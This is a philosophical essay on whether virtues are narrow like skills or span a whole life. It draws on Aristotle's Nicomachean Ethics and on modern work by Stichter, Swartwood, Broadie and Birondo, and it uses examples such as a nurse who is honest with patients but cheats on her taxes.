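# Are virtues local like skills, or do they govern a whole life?

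## What skill, virtue and practical wisdom mean, and three senses of scope

In moral philosophy a virtue is an excellent trait of character, such as honesty, courage or kindness. Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have compared virtues with skills like building, medicine and playing the lyre, and some of them hold that virtues simply are skills. One difficulty with the comparison is scope. Chess players show their skill at the board and surgeons in the operating theatre, but most people expect an honest person to be honest at work, at home and with the tax office, and to know when honesty matters more or less than other things. If skills belong to particular activities and virtues do not, then virtues are probably not skills. Some defenders of the comparison answer that virtues are local too, and that people learn honesty with patients or courage at sea much as they learn chess.

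### The basic terms

A skill is a learned ability to perform well, judged by the standards of some domain. In *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, Matt Stichter (2015) adds that a skilled person can vary the means to an outcome when circumstances change, and that the outcome must be fairly general. For example, speaking French is a skill, but reciting one French sentence is too specific to count as one.

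A domain is a cluster of activities with shared goals and standards of success, such as chess, nursing or firefighting. According to Shepherd, in *Practical structure and moral skill*, every domain has at least one central ideal of success, such as winning in sport or benefit to the patient in medicine. It usually also has several goals, ranked by how central they are to success, and restrictions on which circumstances and actions count. A nurse learns from nursing that a patient's breathing comes before the paperwork, but not how much nursing matters compared with her children or voting.

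A virtue is more than a habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes it as a settled disposition to notice, value, feel, choose and act in characteristic ways, which includes accepting certain considerations as reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only for fear of getting caught does what an honest person would do, but not out of honesty. Honest people also tend to look for honest friends, and they take no pleasure in stories of successful fraud. Virtue comes in degrees, and most people who deserve to be called fairly virtuous have blind spots. For example, someone may be kind even in demanding situations but less kind to strangers whose accents they look down on.

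Practical wisdom (in Greek, *phronesis*) is the ability to judge well how to act and live, taking everything that matters into account. Well-meaning adolescents often fail to do good because they lack experience of people and of consequences, and because they still treat their own inconvenience as a serious reason against being honest or just. A practically wise adult sees which features of a situation matter most. On the traditional view, nobody fully has a virtue without practical wisdom. Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from craft (*techne*), the reasoned ability to make or bring about something, such as a house or health.

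The virtue-as-skill thesis is the claim that virtues are skills, or that they have the structure of skills and people acquire them in the same way. Stichter, in *Virtue as a Skill*, sorts its versions by strength. On the weak version, which Linda Zagzebski holds, virtues draw on skills for the knowledge of how to reach their goals but are not skills themselves. On Aristotle's moderate version, virtue and skill have parallel structures, so studying one helps us understand the other. On the strong version, which Stichter defends, virtues are a type of skill. Julia Annas, a leading defender of the comparison, doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Dougherty (2020), in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*, counts an early paper of hers among the works that identify virtue with skill, but reads her later book as claiming only a likeness. The argument about scope threatens the strong version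 most, because two things can be alike in how people learn them and still differ in how far they reach.

Much of the appeal of comparing virtue to skill comes from two similarities. The first is that both are learned through practice. Russell (2023) points out that Aristotle begins his account of how people acquire virtue with the everyday fact that people get better at things by practising them, as builders and musicians do. The second is that both need judgement that rules do not supply. As people gain expertise in anything, they move from following rules rather mechanically to responding to the particular case. Even many philosophers who base ethics on rules now grant that applying a moral rule correctly requires recognising what matters in the situation.

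### The scope objection and the local reply

The scope objection runs as follows.

1. A skill is an ability to perform well by the standards of a limited domain.
2. The standards of a limited domain do not settle how to act outside it, or how much the domain's own goals matter compared with other goals.
3. A virtue guides conduct in every part of life, including choices between the goals of different domains.
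4. Therefore virtues are not skills.

The scope objection differs from a more familiar one about what people are willing to do with an ability. A chess master who loses a game on purpose is no less skilled for it, while a person who is cruel on purpose is less kind. The scope objection would remain even if every skilled person always tried their hardest.

Stichter illustrates the second premise with an expert tennis player who comes across a car accident on her way to a match. She stops to help the victims, knowing that she will miss the match. Her decision rests on the judgement that lives are worth more than tennis, and it is admirable, but nobody would say that it makes her a better tennis player. The point is clearer with a vicious skill. An expert torturer can be wholly committed to the standards of torture, but if he acquired practical wisdom, he would give torture up.

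Stichter accepts this difference but keeps the strong thesis. On his account, virtues are the skills that deal with morality, and they require practical wisdom because their subject matter is moral. Musical performance is likewise a matter of skill, even though most skills don't involve music. This answers anyone who thinks that a single special feature disqualifies virtue from being a skill. But a narrower form of the scope objection remains, because Stichter also concedes that one part of practical wisdom, a general understanding of what makes human lives go well or badly, is hard to explain as a skill. Virtue would then be skill plus something else, and that addition would explain what, according to the objection, skill cannot explain. Other skill theorists challenge the first premise. Annas, for instance, speaks of a "global skill" of living one's life well, which would make life as a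 whole the relevant domain.

The local reply denies the third premise by distinguishing two kinds of trait. A global trait shows itself reliably across many different kinds of situation, while a local trait is stable within one kind and need not appear in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* uses temperance as its example. A person with the global trait shows restraint every time she eats in a restaurant, and also when she drinks, eats at home, or is alone. Webber (2006), in *Virtue, Character and Situation*, gives "office-party-temperance" as an example of a local trait. Situationists, who hold that situations explain much of the behaviour usually credited to broad character traits, think that behaviour comes from local traits. The idea can also appeal to people who aren't situationists. Neera Badhwar rejects the assumption that virtue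 and practical wisdom are global because it is too demanding for people with limited knowledge and emotional resources.

If virtues are local, the mismatch with skills disappears. Shepherd, who writes about moral skill and leaves open whether virtue is a skill, illustrates how this might work. A good ski patroller has learned to be patient with tourists, brave in physical danger and calm with the badly injured. A good professor has learned to handle differences of power among students and colleagues, and to keep young researchers confident. Shepherd expects that if the two changed places, each would struggle morally as well as technically. This relies on the example seeming plausible, and a reader might reply that the patroller would still be patient even if he knew nothing about universities.

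The reply seems to create a problem, because moral considerations arise regardless of the boundaries between roles. Shepherd takes an example from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen: a teacher is going over the argument of a paper with a student and notices that the student is in serious distress. The teacher should stop teaching and start comforting. Skill at teaching arguments does not include knowing when to make that switch, and neither, presumably, does skill at comforting. The same problem arises whenever two kinds of value conflict. It may be honest to tell someone a hurtful truth but kind to stay silent. The traditional answer is that a person with practical wisdom sees which consideration outweighs the other in a given case, or sees that the conflict was only apparent, but someone who has learned honesty in one setting and kindness in another may have no way to decide.

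Robert Adams allows that "frail and fragmentary" traits can still be virtues, so he has to give up the idea that practical wisdom is central to every virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on virtue ethics treats this as a substantial sacrifice. How substantial it is depends on what a theory of virtue is for. A theory with no answer to such conflicts is missing something important if it is meant to describe an ideal, but it might be accurate as a description of the people we actually meet.

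### Three things that "scope" can mean

"Scope" can mean at least three different things, and an argument about one may prove nothing about the others. The objection and the reply both treat scope as a single quantity that a trait has more or less of. The labels below are for convenience and are not established terms.

*Breadth* is the range of situations in which a person shows a trait or skill. A person who is honest at work, at home and with strangers has broader honesty than one who is honest only at work.

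*Ranking of ends* means judging how much each goal matters compared with all the others, not only how to reach it. The tennis player did this at the roadside.

*Unity of a life* means that a person judges her conduct in different roles and periods by one set of commitments, even if she does not always live up to them. For example, she judges herself by the same commitments whether she is acting as a mother, an employee or a neighbour.

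An older division separates three features that John Doris attributes to the traditional picture of character, according to a review of his book *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Consistency means that a trait appears across a wide variety of relevant situations, and stability means that it appears repeatedly in similar ones. Evaluative integration means that good traits tend to occur together, so that an honest person is more likely to be compassionate than callous. Only consistency is close to breadth, and a person could have all three features without ever having weighed one goal against another.

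A person can have a broad trait without being able to rank ends. A man might tell the truth to his employer, his children, the customs officer and his dying aunt, and also to a violent stranger who asks where a neighbour is hiding. His truthfulness is about as broad as it could be, but he doesn't know how much truth matters compared with a person's life.

Unity can also exist without a ranking of ends. An heir to a family firm might choose his friends, his wife and his politics for the good of the firm throughout his adult life. Everything he does serves this one commitment, but he took it over from his father and has never asked whether the firm deserves it.

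Breadth and unity can each occur without the other. A police officer shows courage on patrol, in hospital and in front of hostile crowds, but also at weekends, when he joins a gang in crimes he would arrest other people for. His courage is broad, but he lives by two sets of standards. A woman expects herself to be patient everywhere but regularly loses her temper with her teenage son. She apologizes every time because she thinks she owes him the same patience she owes her colleagues. Her patience has a large gap, but her life has more unity than the officer's.

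The three are probably not independent in their complete form. Someone who ranked every goal correctly, and acted on that ranking everywhere, would also have breadth and unity. Ordinary people have each of the three only in part, and can easily have more of one than of another.

### The nurse

A nurse might never hide an error from a patient, yet lie on her tax return every spring. If she gives a patient the wrong dose, she says so, even when nobody else would have found out and even when the admission will harm her.

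She may be faultless as a nurse, since filling in tax forms is no part of nursing. On a simple version of the skill view, she is good at one thing and bad at another, like a surgeon who cannot play chess, and there is nothing more to explain. Most people would object that her tax return gives some reason to doubt her honesty, whereas playing chess badly gives no reason to doubt a surgeon's skill at surgery. A defender of local virtue can answer that she has a real virtue, honesty with patients, and lacks a different one. Each of the three senses of scope raises a different question about her.

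The breadth of her honesty depends on where else she is honest. She might be truthful with colleagues, friends and shopkeepers, in which case the tax return looks like a blind spot in a broad trait. Or she might be truthful only at the bedside. The two facts given so far are consistent with both possibilities, so we would need to observe more of her conduct to tell which is right.

Ranking of ends concerns what she does when honesty conflicts with something else of value. Suppose a colleague made the error, and reporting it will end the career of that colleague, a single parent who has never made another. Can she judge how much the patient's claim to the truth weighs against that? And when she fills in the form, has she compared the money with what she owes other taxpayers, or does she simply want it?

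Her life has unity, in this sense, if one set of commitments covers both her conduct on the ward and her tax return. She may never have thought about the two together, and may feel uncomfortable if a friend mentions both. Philosophers call this compartmentalization: living by different standards in different parts of one's life without considering them together. Or she may believe that people owe honesty to those who depend on them, and that the state does not depend on her. That view connects the two, so her life has unity, and her mistake, if she is making one, is in how she ranks her ends. An observer could not tell from her behaviour alone which of these descriptions fits her.

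Several kinds of evidence bear on such cases. Philosophical arguments, from Aristotle's to Alasdair MacIntyre's, bear mainly on ranking of ends and on unity, because they concern what virtue would have to be to guide a life. Studies of behaviour bear on breadth, by comparing what the same people do in different situations. Experiments on transfer measure how much a skill learned in one setting helps in another, which matters if people learn virtues as they learn skills. Evidence from the professions concerns people like the nurse, whose work has its own moral standards. Histories of perpetrators test unity severely, since some perpetrators were decent at home and took part in atrocities at work. Researchers can also train a language model, a computer program that learns from large amounts of text, to behave a certain way in one narrow context and then check whether it behaves that way in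 others.

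## Aristotle's contrast between crafts and practical wisdom

The scope objection goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, mostly to Book VI, which deals with the virtues of the intellect. Readers have to assemble the objection from several passages in which Aristotle is usually making another point. References such as 1140a25 give the page, column and line in the standard edition of the Greek text.

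### The passages

Aristotle begins *Book 1* by observing that every craft, inquiry and action seems to aim at some good. Medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a ship, and generalship at victory. Some aims serve others, as bridle-making serves riding and cavalry riding serves generalship, and the higher aim matters more because people pursue the lower one for its sake (I.1, 1094a9-16). In I.2 he adds that if we want one thing for itself and everything else for its sake, that thing is the highest good (1094a18-22). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* explains that he expects everyone to call it *eudaimonia* (happiness or living well) but to disagree about what it consists in.

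In VI.2, Aristotle also distinguishes between kinds of end. Whoever makes something makes it for a purpose, so a product is an end only "in a particular relation", while good action is an end without qualification (1139b1-4). A shoe, for example, is worth having for what someone does in it.

VI.5 then describes the practically wise person, who deliberates well about the good life in general and not just about what promotes health or strength (1140a25-28). Aristotle's example is the statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general. VI.9 similarly distinguishes deliberating well without qualification from deliberating well relative to a particular end (1142b28-31). Aristotle does not count it as excellent deliberation when a clever scoundrel correctly works out how to get what he wants, because what he gets is a great evil (1142b18-22).

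Put together, the argument looks like this.

1. Each craft aims at a particular end, such as health or victory.
2. Knowing how to reach a particular end does not tell anyone how much that end matters in a good life.
3. Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about the good life in general.
4. Therefore no craft is practical wisdom.
5. Virtue in the strict sense requires practical wisdom.
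6. Therefore mastering crafts is not enough to make a person virtuous.

The argument depends most on its second step, which is the least explicit in the text. A general may know everything about winning a war without knowing whether it is worth fighting.

### Making, acting and limited ends

Aristotle gives a different reason in VI.5, where he states why practical wisdom is not a craft. Crafts make things, practical wisdom is concerned with action, and making and acting differ in kind (1140b1-7). A builder builds for the sake of the house, whereas good action is its own end. This contrast is easy to confuse with the one between limited ends and the unqualified end, especially since Aristotle moves from one to the other within a sentence in VI.2.

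The contrast between making and acting concerns whether the end lies outside the activity or within it. In a dissertation on Aristotle's ethics, Jagannathan gives the example of someone whose end is to be in Prague. Any means will do, so if asking for a ticket to Warsaw reliably produced a ticket to Prague, the traveller would ask for Warsaw. But someone who aims to act generously has to be generous in how she does it. The separate contrast between limited and unqualified ends concerns how much of life the end covers.

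Medicine counts as a craft on both contrasts, since health is distinct from the treatment that produces it and is only one good among many. The example therefore cannot show which contrast supports the scope objection. Navigation has the same limitation, because the pilot aims at a safe arrival, and skill in piloting is not enough to judge whether the voyage was worth making.

Flute-playing is a more useful test because it leaves no product behind. Vanderveen (2008), in *Practical Rationality in the Nicomachean Ethics*, puts playing the cithara, a kind of lyre, among the crafts whose end is the performance itself. In this respect flute-playing resembles good action, which is also its own end. But skill at the flute does not equip a player to decide whether to practise tonight or sit with a sick friend. Her skill is limited because music is one end among others, even if she plays for the sake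 of playing. Aristotle remarks that whether ends are activities or products makes no difference to how they are ordered (1094a16-18).

So the scope objection rests on limited ends and does not depend on the distinction between making and acting, which has problems. In VI.4 Aristotle insists that every craft is a matter of making (1140a16-17), which fits flute-playing badly. Plato counted medicine, piloting and flute-playing as crafts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne*, and in his *Charmides* Socrates defends the view that calculation has a subject matter even though it produces nothing like a house. Birondo, in *Aristotle and Expertise*, cites Julia Annas's complaint that the distinction is artificial and goes against Aristotle's usage elsewhere.

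Aristotle compares ethics to medicine and navigation because all three require judgement beyond rules (II.2, 1104a7-10), so this requirement does not separate practical wisdom from craft either.

### Wisdom "in some particular respect"

After describing the wise person, Aristotle notes that people also call someone wise "in some particular respect" when he has reasoned well towards a good end that no craft covers (1140a28-30). Aristotle gives no example, but one might be a woman whom all her relatives consult about family quarrels. He infers from this usage that someone who deliberates well in general is wise in general.

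In this remark, Aristotle concedes that people can be wise about one part of life. In VI.8 he goes further and distinguishes practical wisdom about one's own affairs, the household, lawmaking and politics (1141b29-33). He also thinks practical wisdom depends on experience, which is why young people can be good mathematicians but not practically wise (1142a11-16). Since nobody has experience of everything, we would expect most people to be wiser about some parts of life than others.

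This gives some support to the defender of local virtue, but very little to the defender of virtue as a skill. Aristotle says that no craft covers the ends in question, so the family peacemaker shows that good judgement can be local without showing that it is a craft. He also doubts that the parts of wisdom can stand alone, since a person's own good perhaps cannot exist without a household and a form of government (1142a9-10). The peacemaker's judgement might fail when keeping the peace means hiding a theft. A defender of local virtue could reply that she is still wise about most quarrels, and that this is as much wisdom as people usually have. Aristotle could accept that as a remark about how people use the word "wise", but what he says in VI.13 prevents him from accepting that she therefore has a virtue in the strict sense.

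### Why one virtue would bring all the others

In Nicomachean Ethics VI.13, Aristotle distinguishes natural virtue from virtue in the strict sense. Some people are brave or fair-minded from birth, but these qualities can do harm without understanding, much as a strong body that moves without sight falls heavily (1144b4-12). A person can have one natural virtue and lack another. Strict virtue includes practical wisdom, and Aristotle claims that whoever has practical wisdom has all the virtues of character (1144b32-1145a2).

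The claim depends on wisdom and virtue each requiring the other. Broadie (1991) argues in *Ethics with Aristotle* that virtue requires wisdom because only the agent's own astuteness can produce brave or just actions that are his own. A virtue that is only obedience needs parents, rulers or laws to prompt it. Wisdom requires virtue because vice distorts a person's view of what is worth pursuing (1144a31-36). A greedy man, for example, often fails even to notice when he should give.

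Aristotle's practical wisdom covers everything that is good or bad for a human being. If it came in separate portions, one for danger and another for money, a man could have the first without the second and be brave but mean, and the virtues would not be united. Suppose a greedy man has to decide whether to testify against a powerful neighbour who has offered him money to keep quiet. He isn't frightened, but he overrates the money and stays silent, so his greed has spoiled his judgement about when to take a risk. Jagannathan reaches a similar conclusion by starting from what virtuous people aim at. Nobody could sensibly organise a whole life around generosity alone. A generous person aims at doing well, which is also the aim of the other virtues, and pursuing it takes practical wisdom.

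The thesis seems false of most people. Almost everyone knows somebody who is brave but stingy, or kind but not always truthful. Aristotle can answer that these people have only natural virtue, or the lesser virtue that a good upbringing produces before wisdom completes it. This answer is consistent, but it implies that hardly anyone has even one virtue in the strict sense, and that no observation of ordinary people could count against the thesis.

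Magnificence poses a difficulty even for the ideal case. Aristotle counts it as a virtue, but it means spending well on a grand scale, which takes a fortune, so a wise person of modest means would apparently lack it.

The argument's most doubtful step is the inference that a single fault ruins a person's whole judgement. Greed may distort decisions only where money is at stake, and many acts of courage have nothing to do with money. If wisdom comes in degrees, the argument supports the weaker claim that a serious fault in one area gives some reason to distrust a person's judgement in connected areas. This explains why the nurse's tax return bothers people, without implying that her honesty with patients is a sham. Susan Wolf defends another weaker version, on which the virtues share a body of knowledge.

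### Does the wise person need a picture of the good life?

Sarah Broadie rejected what she called the "Grand End" view, on which a wise person must know what the good life is and work from that knowledge. The view might seem to follow if practical wisdom concerns the good life in general. Hacker-Wright (2023), in *Practical Wisdom, Extended Rationality, and Human Agency*, quotes her description of this end as an "explicit, comprehensive, substantial vision" that guides all its owner's deliberations and justifies all her choices. In John Cooper's version, the wise person has a list of ends together with weights or principles for ordering them. Broadie admitted that her description exaggerates what anyone had directly attributed to Aristotle, but she thought that interpreters leaned towards it.

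Hacker-Wright collects three objections to the view, drawn from Broadie and the philosophers John McDowell and Rosalind Hursthouse. The first is that the view is too demanding, because a wise person would have to be a philosopher or have learned from one, whereas plenty of good people have hardly thought about *eudaimonia*. The second is that it would sometimes lead to wrong actions, because a person bent on realising a fixed vision would have to commit an injustice whenever the vision required one. The third is that no plan can contain complete instructions for its own use. Someone with a perfect list of weighted ends would still have to recognise when a friendship is at stake in a particular conversation.

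On Broadie's alternative view, a person starts deliberating from an ordinary goal prompted by her circumstances, such as getting a degree or making a fortune. She asks whether pursuing it in this situation would conflict with other things she cares about. Whether she judges this correctly depends on her character.

Richard Kraut, a philosopher at Northwestern University, replied in 1993 with "In Defense of the Grand End", a review of Broadie's book. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Aristotle's ethics, he holds that adults need a coherent plan of life and an understanding of how friendship, pleasure, honour, wealth and virtue fit together. But he thinks their deliberation usually begins with something concrete, such as a friend who needs help, and only occasionally with a premise about happiness. He therefore accepts much of what Broadie says about everyday decisions, while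 holding that a general understanding still lies behind them.

Inglis (2014) argues in *Philosophical Virtue* that rulers need this understanding because they make laws to promote virtue and must start from a clear grasp of the human good. That leaves open whether private people need it, and Jessica Moss suggests that they might manage with a humbler, everyday wisdom. Jagannathan finds little basis in the text for two grades of wisdom, since Aristotle never separates listeners who want to live well from those who want to improve their cities. Jagannathan adds that people can also learn what makes the virtues good without philosophy. For example, a person may come to see that generosity sustains friendships and keeps people from caring too much about possessions. She uses this knowledge when she thinks about how she wants her children to live, and her deliberation starts from it, though she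 doesn't deduce her actions from it.

Hacker-Wright objects that Broadie's picture leaves out what people do over long stretches of time. Making a fortune can take a lifetime, so it seems arbitrary to let the wise person deliberate about that but not about the shape of her life. He imagines someone who cares equally about raising children, writing philosophy and composing music. Day after day, this person works on the music instead of a paper that is due. Each choice is reasonable, but when the deadline passes, he has acted irrationally over the whole period. Hacker-Wright also cites Augustine's *Confessions*, where Augustine, on his way to deliver a speech full of lies in praise of the emperor, passes a cheerful drunken beggar and concludes that the beggar is better off. Augustine was judging the kind of life he was leading, and he didn't need a philosophical theory to do it.

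The scope objection does not depend on which side of this dispute is right. A person might rank ends as they come into conflict, without having a list. Broadie's wise person still weighs a goal against everything else she cares about, so she is not confined to a single domain. The dispute matters more for the unity of a life. Augustine began to doubt his career, and it is hard to see how he could have done so by only comparing the goals that each occasion suggested. Hacker-Wright seems right about that, although he asks only for some reflection on one's main commitments, which anyone could manage and which falls well short of a Grand End.

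### Birondo's case for wisdom within a craft

Everything so far assumes that the crafts have nothing like practical wisdom. Birondo thinks Aristotle was wrong to assume this, and that Matt Stichter repeats the mistake by reserving practical wisdom for moral skills in his version of the skill view. On Aristotle's view, human life has a fixed end, *eudaimonia*, just as medicine has the fixed end of health. In both cases the hard part is working out what the end requires in a particular situation. Birondo gives the example of a doctor whose patient is suffering incurably, is competent to make decisions, and asks to come off life support. The doctor has to work out whether pursuing health in this case means granting the request.

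According to Birondo, complex forms of expertise such as medicine, law, farming and policing have their own "practical intelligence", which combines judgement about the craft's end with commitment to that end. Simpler activities like bricklaying may lack it. This practical intelligence differs from the wisdom "in some particular respect" that Aristotle describes in VI.5, which is only good deliberation about a limited matter and need not include the right motives.

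Birondo's cases also count against Aristotle's remark that in a craft a deliberate mistake is better than an accidental one (1140b22-24). A surgeon who makes only half-hearted attempts at routine life-saving operations cannot defend her expertise by saying that she could do them properly if she wanted to. An unfaithful husband's claim that he could be faithful if he wanted to is no better. If a prosecutor breaks procedure and causes a mistrial that frees a war criminal, learning that she did it on purpose would not restore anyone's confidence in her. Birondo grants that the surgeon and the prosecutor still have skill in a thin, or "anemic", sense, but denies that they are experts. Birondo suggests that Aristotle overlooked the fuller sense of skill partly because he lived in a slave economy, where well-bred Athenians cared about what craftsmen produced and not about the spirit in which they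 worked.

The cases are persuasive about motivation, but they can be described another way. The philosopher Gary Watson distinguishes being good at tennis from being a good tennis player, which also requires commitment to the game. One could likewise say that the prosecutor is good at prosecuting but a bad prosecutor. Birondo answers that being a good prosecutor means only performing well as one, but the disagreement may only be about how to use the word "expertise".

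The life-support case raises a more serious doubt. The reasons for granting the request are the patient's right to decide and the relief of her suffering, and neither is obviously part of health. The case might therefore show that good doctors need judgement from outside medicine. Birondo could reply that medicine has come to include these aims, since experts reflect on the ends of their practice as it develops. This reply is plausible for medicine, but it makes the boundary between a domain and the rest of life much less clear than either side usually assumes.

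If Birondo is right, some domains contain their own ranking of ends and involve real commitment, so a nurse's honesty with patients could belong to her expertise as a nurse. This makes local virtue easier to understand. But her expertise would still not rank nursing against the rest of her life, and Birondo acknowledges a remaining gap between virtue and expertise, since people can choose whether to be doctors but not whether to be human. Such expertise can also serve terrible ends. Birondo allows that drug cartel hitmen could have it, but says their apparent courage is only an imitation, because genuine courage depends on the goodness of a whole human life.

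## Whether anyone can be an expert at living

Some skill theorists think that a wider expertise, unlike a nurse's, could settle how much nursing matters compared with the rest of her life. Practical wisdom would then be expert skill at living. The philosopher Jason Swartwood defends this idea in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill* (2013) by comparing wise people with experienced firefighters.

### Swartwood's argument

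Swartwood means the wisdom that some real people might reach, not the perfect wisdom of someone who never goes wrong. The argument has three premises.

1. Wisdom is understanding how to conduct oneself, all things considered, and this is a domain in which good choices are complex and hard to carry out.
2. In a domain like that, human understanding of how to conduct oneself almost certainly consists of five abilities: intuitive, deliberative, metacognitive, self-regulative and self-cultivating.
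3. Expert decision-making skill in such domains is that same set of abilities.
4. Therefore wisdom almost certainly consists of the five abilities, and it is an expert decision-making skill.

In the first premise, "understanding" means an ability. Someone who understands how to train dogs can work out, reliably and not by luck, what a particular dog's behaviour calls for. If a dog avoids looking at people, she gives it a treat whenever it does look. She also knows how to manage her own fear or tiredness when the dog is difficult. Wisdom is the same kind of ability applied to living. A wise woman whose friend has lied to her recognises that honesty between them is what matters now, and she confronts the friend gently. Such choices are complex because many considerations interact and time is short. They are also hard to carry out because they demand control over one's feelings and motives,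 whereas a chess player who has found the right move has no trouble making it.

The other two premises rest on psychological research, above all on the recognition-primed decision model, a theory of expert judgement associated with the psychologist Gary Klein. Researchers developed it by studying firefighters, especially the commanders who direct crews at the scene. A commander has little time to decide how to contain the fire and keep everyone safe. According to the model, she usually recognises the fire as a kind she has dealt with before, and a course of action comes to mind straight away, without her listing and comparing options. If she has time, she imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work. For instance, she might think of sending a crew up the back stairs, then picture them on the landing and realise that it is directly above the fire. When a fire is unlike anything she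 has met, she has to reason more slowly from what she knows. Researchers have since found the same pattern in chess, military tactics, physics problem-solving and grain inspection.

Swartwood derives the first three abilities from this model and the last two from wider research on expertise:

- Intuitive ability is recognising what to do quickly and without conscious effort.
- Deliberative ability is searching for an answer, or testing one, when intuition is silent or doubtful.
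- Metacognitive ability is judging when to trust intuition and when to stop and think.
- Self-regulative ability is managing one's feelings, motives and surroundings so as to do what one has decided.
- Self-cultivating ability is choosing the practice and experience that will improve the other abilities over the years.

Swartwood expects wisdom to take this form because the abilities in the model recur across the complex domains that researchers have studied, and explains this by the limits of human thought. Recognition is fast but sometimes wrong, so people need deliberation to correct it and some way of deciding which to rely on. This is convincing for the first three abilities, but the evidence on self-regulation is thinner. It comes mainly from music, writing and sport, and Swartwood generalises from there to every demanding domain. Even so, living well probably takes at least as much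 self-control as playing a sport.

If the argument works, it also settles a disagreement among skill theorists. Annas holds that virtuous people grasp general principles behind their decisions, while Matt Stichter objects that experts often act on intuitions they cannot put into words. On Swartwood's account, wise people, like experts, both grasp principles and act on such intuitions.

Swartwood defines understanding in a domain as the ability to identify what a situation requires to achieve that domain's goals, and the reliance on goals is the weak point. A fire service already has goals when recruits join. The definition fits living only if living has goals too, and critics doubt either that it has them in the same sense or that anyone could learn to achieve them as firefighters do.

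### Fixed ends and competing goals

Stichter, in *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, agrees that much of practical wisdom is ordinary expertise. He borrows an example from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse in which two people see a child swept away by a river. One jumps in at once and cannot catch up. The other runs along the bank until she is well ahead of the child, then jumps in and saves it. Both want equally to save the child, but only one knows how.

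In Stichter's view, Swartwood's five abilities are only this kind of know-how. The end of a skill is fixed, and the expert knows how to reach it. Wisdom includes judging whether the end is worth pursuing, as his tennis player did when she stopped at the accident. Calling the skill a moral one doesn't help, because a person can become excellent by the standards of a moral code without ever asking whether the code is right. Stichter's example is someone trying to be the best Nazi he can be.

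Swartwood had anticipated the objection that experts reason only about means. Firefighters want to put out the fire and to protect the public, their colleagues and property, and these goals can conflict. A commander may have to choose between rescuing someone and controlling the fire. She then has to decide what counts as fighting that fire well, which is more than choosing a means. Swartwood compares her to a woman who learns that her dying brother's wife has been unfaithful. The woman wants to be kind but has to decide whether kindness means telling her brother or sparing him.

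Stichter replies that the fire commander's goals are fixed even though she has several. She balances them without asking whether lives are worth saving or whether she should be a firefighter at all.

Stichter has the stronger argument here, although he understates what the commander does. The fire service gives her a list of goals, but no list could specify how much each one matters at every fire, so she ranks them herself. The scope objection, however, is about how the goals of firefighting compare with goals outside it. Suppose that night shifts are ruining her marriage and she is considering a desk job. She could know everything about fires and still have no idea whether to take it.

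Ten years later, Swartwood gave a better example in *Practice for Wisdom*. New teachers may accept that their job is to get students through standardised tests, but expert teachers have had to work out whether they are aiming at test results, skills, academic habits or intellectual character, which means questioning the view of teaching they inherited. If teaching is a skill, at least one skill includes setting ends. But a teacher who decides that curiosity matters more than marks is presumably relying on a view of what will be good for her students as adults, and that view is not specific to classrooms. The same doubt arose about Birondo's doctor, who seemed to need judgement from outside medicine. The teacher could also understand the aims of teaching well without knowing how much of her own life to give to it.

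None of this proves that a skill of living is impossible. Swartwood grants that wisdom differs from firefighting, because an expert firefighter could use her knowledge to set fires, while a wise person could not use wisdom for bad ends. He describes this as a difference in the range of goals considered. The domain of an expert at living would include every goal. Facts about tennis and firefighting cannot refute this idea, because they concern narrower skills. A better objection would be that nobody could acquire such a broad skill.

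### Jacobson's feedback objection

Daniel Jacobson raised that objection in 2005. He thinks a single virtue such as kindness may well resemble a skill, since people can learn from experience what kindness calls for. But kindness, honesty and loyalty sometimes seem to require different things, and Jacobson argues that the ability to decide between them "is not a plausible human skill". Swartwood sets out the reasoning in his 2013 doctoral dissertation, *Cultivating Practical Wisdom*.

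1. If wisdom is an expert skill, then at least some people have a real chance of developing it through practice and experience.
2. They have that chance only if they can get adequate feedback on their decisions about what to do, all things considered.
3. Nobody can get adequate feedback on such decisions.
4. Therefore wisdom is not an expert skill.

Research that Swartwood himself relies on strongly supports the second premise. Daniel Kahneman and Klein found that people develop reliable intuition only where practice brings clear and accurate feedback. Practice doesn't bring such feedback in fields like stock trading and historical forecasting, where supposed experts usually do worse than someone applying a good rule of thumb. A skill theorist who uses this research to show what wisdom consists of must also take account of what it shows about how people become wise.

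The third premise depends on where feedback about a life could come from. Chess players find out whether they won. After an important decision, a person has her own satisfaction or regret and the praise or blame of others. Jacobson objects that both reflect the standards she grew up with, which may be wrong. An example from Nancy Snow supports his objection, though Stichter quotes it for a different purpose. False beliefs about the nature of women and of enslaved African Americans led to false beliefs about which traits were virtues in them, and these errors benefited the people who made them. A slave owner who judged his conduct by his conscience and his neighbours' opinions would probably have concluded that he was acting well.

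Stichter adds the problem of delayed feedback. Piloting a large ship in harbour is harder to learn than driving a car, partly because the pilot has to wait to see the effect of what he does. The effects of a decision on a whole life can take decades to appear. Suppose a woman takes a job abroad and misses her father's last years. Her contentment ten years later is poor evidence that she chose well, because the move also changed what she cares about, and she will never know how she would have felt if she had stayed.

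Swartwood rejects the obvious reply that people can learn from the wise. A learner would first have to recognise who is wise, and if her own standards are faulty, she will tend to choose teachers who share those faults. Chess players avoid this problem because anyone can see who wins.

People can also check whether their own judgements fit together. Someone who thinks about why drunk driving is wrong may notice that texting while driving is wrong for the same reason. Swartwood grants that this is not enough either, and gives the example of James, who in his youth felt torn about giving money to people begging in the street. Years of working in the service industry make James feel that people in general should be more self-reliant, and the conflict disappears. He has learned no new facts about beggars. His views are more coherent, but this does not show that they are better.

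Swartwood's own answer is that people can also get feedback on how they make decisions. A woman may discover that she holds a view only because her friends do, that she looked only for evidence in its favour, or that she never imagined how her decision would affect other people. She can recognise these as faults even while she feels sure of the decision, so she can check it without relying on that feeling. He compares her to someone who uses the stars and the flight of birds to predict whether couples will stay together. Doing this more carefully would not help, but a predictor who cares about being right might start to look for methods whose predictions come true.

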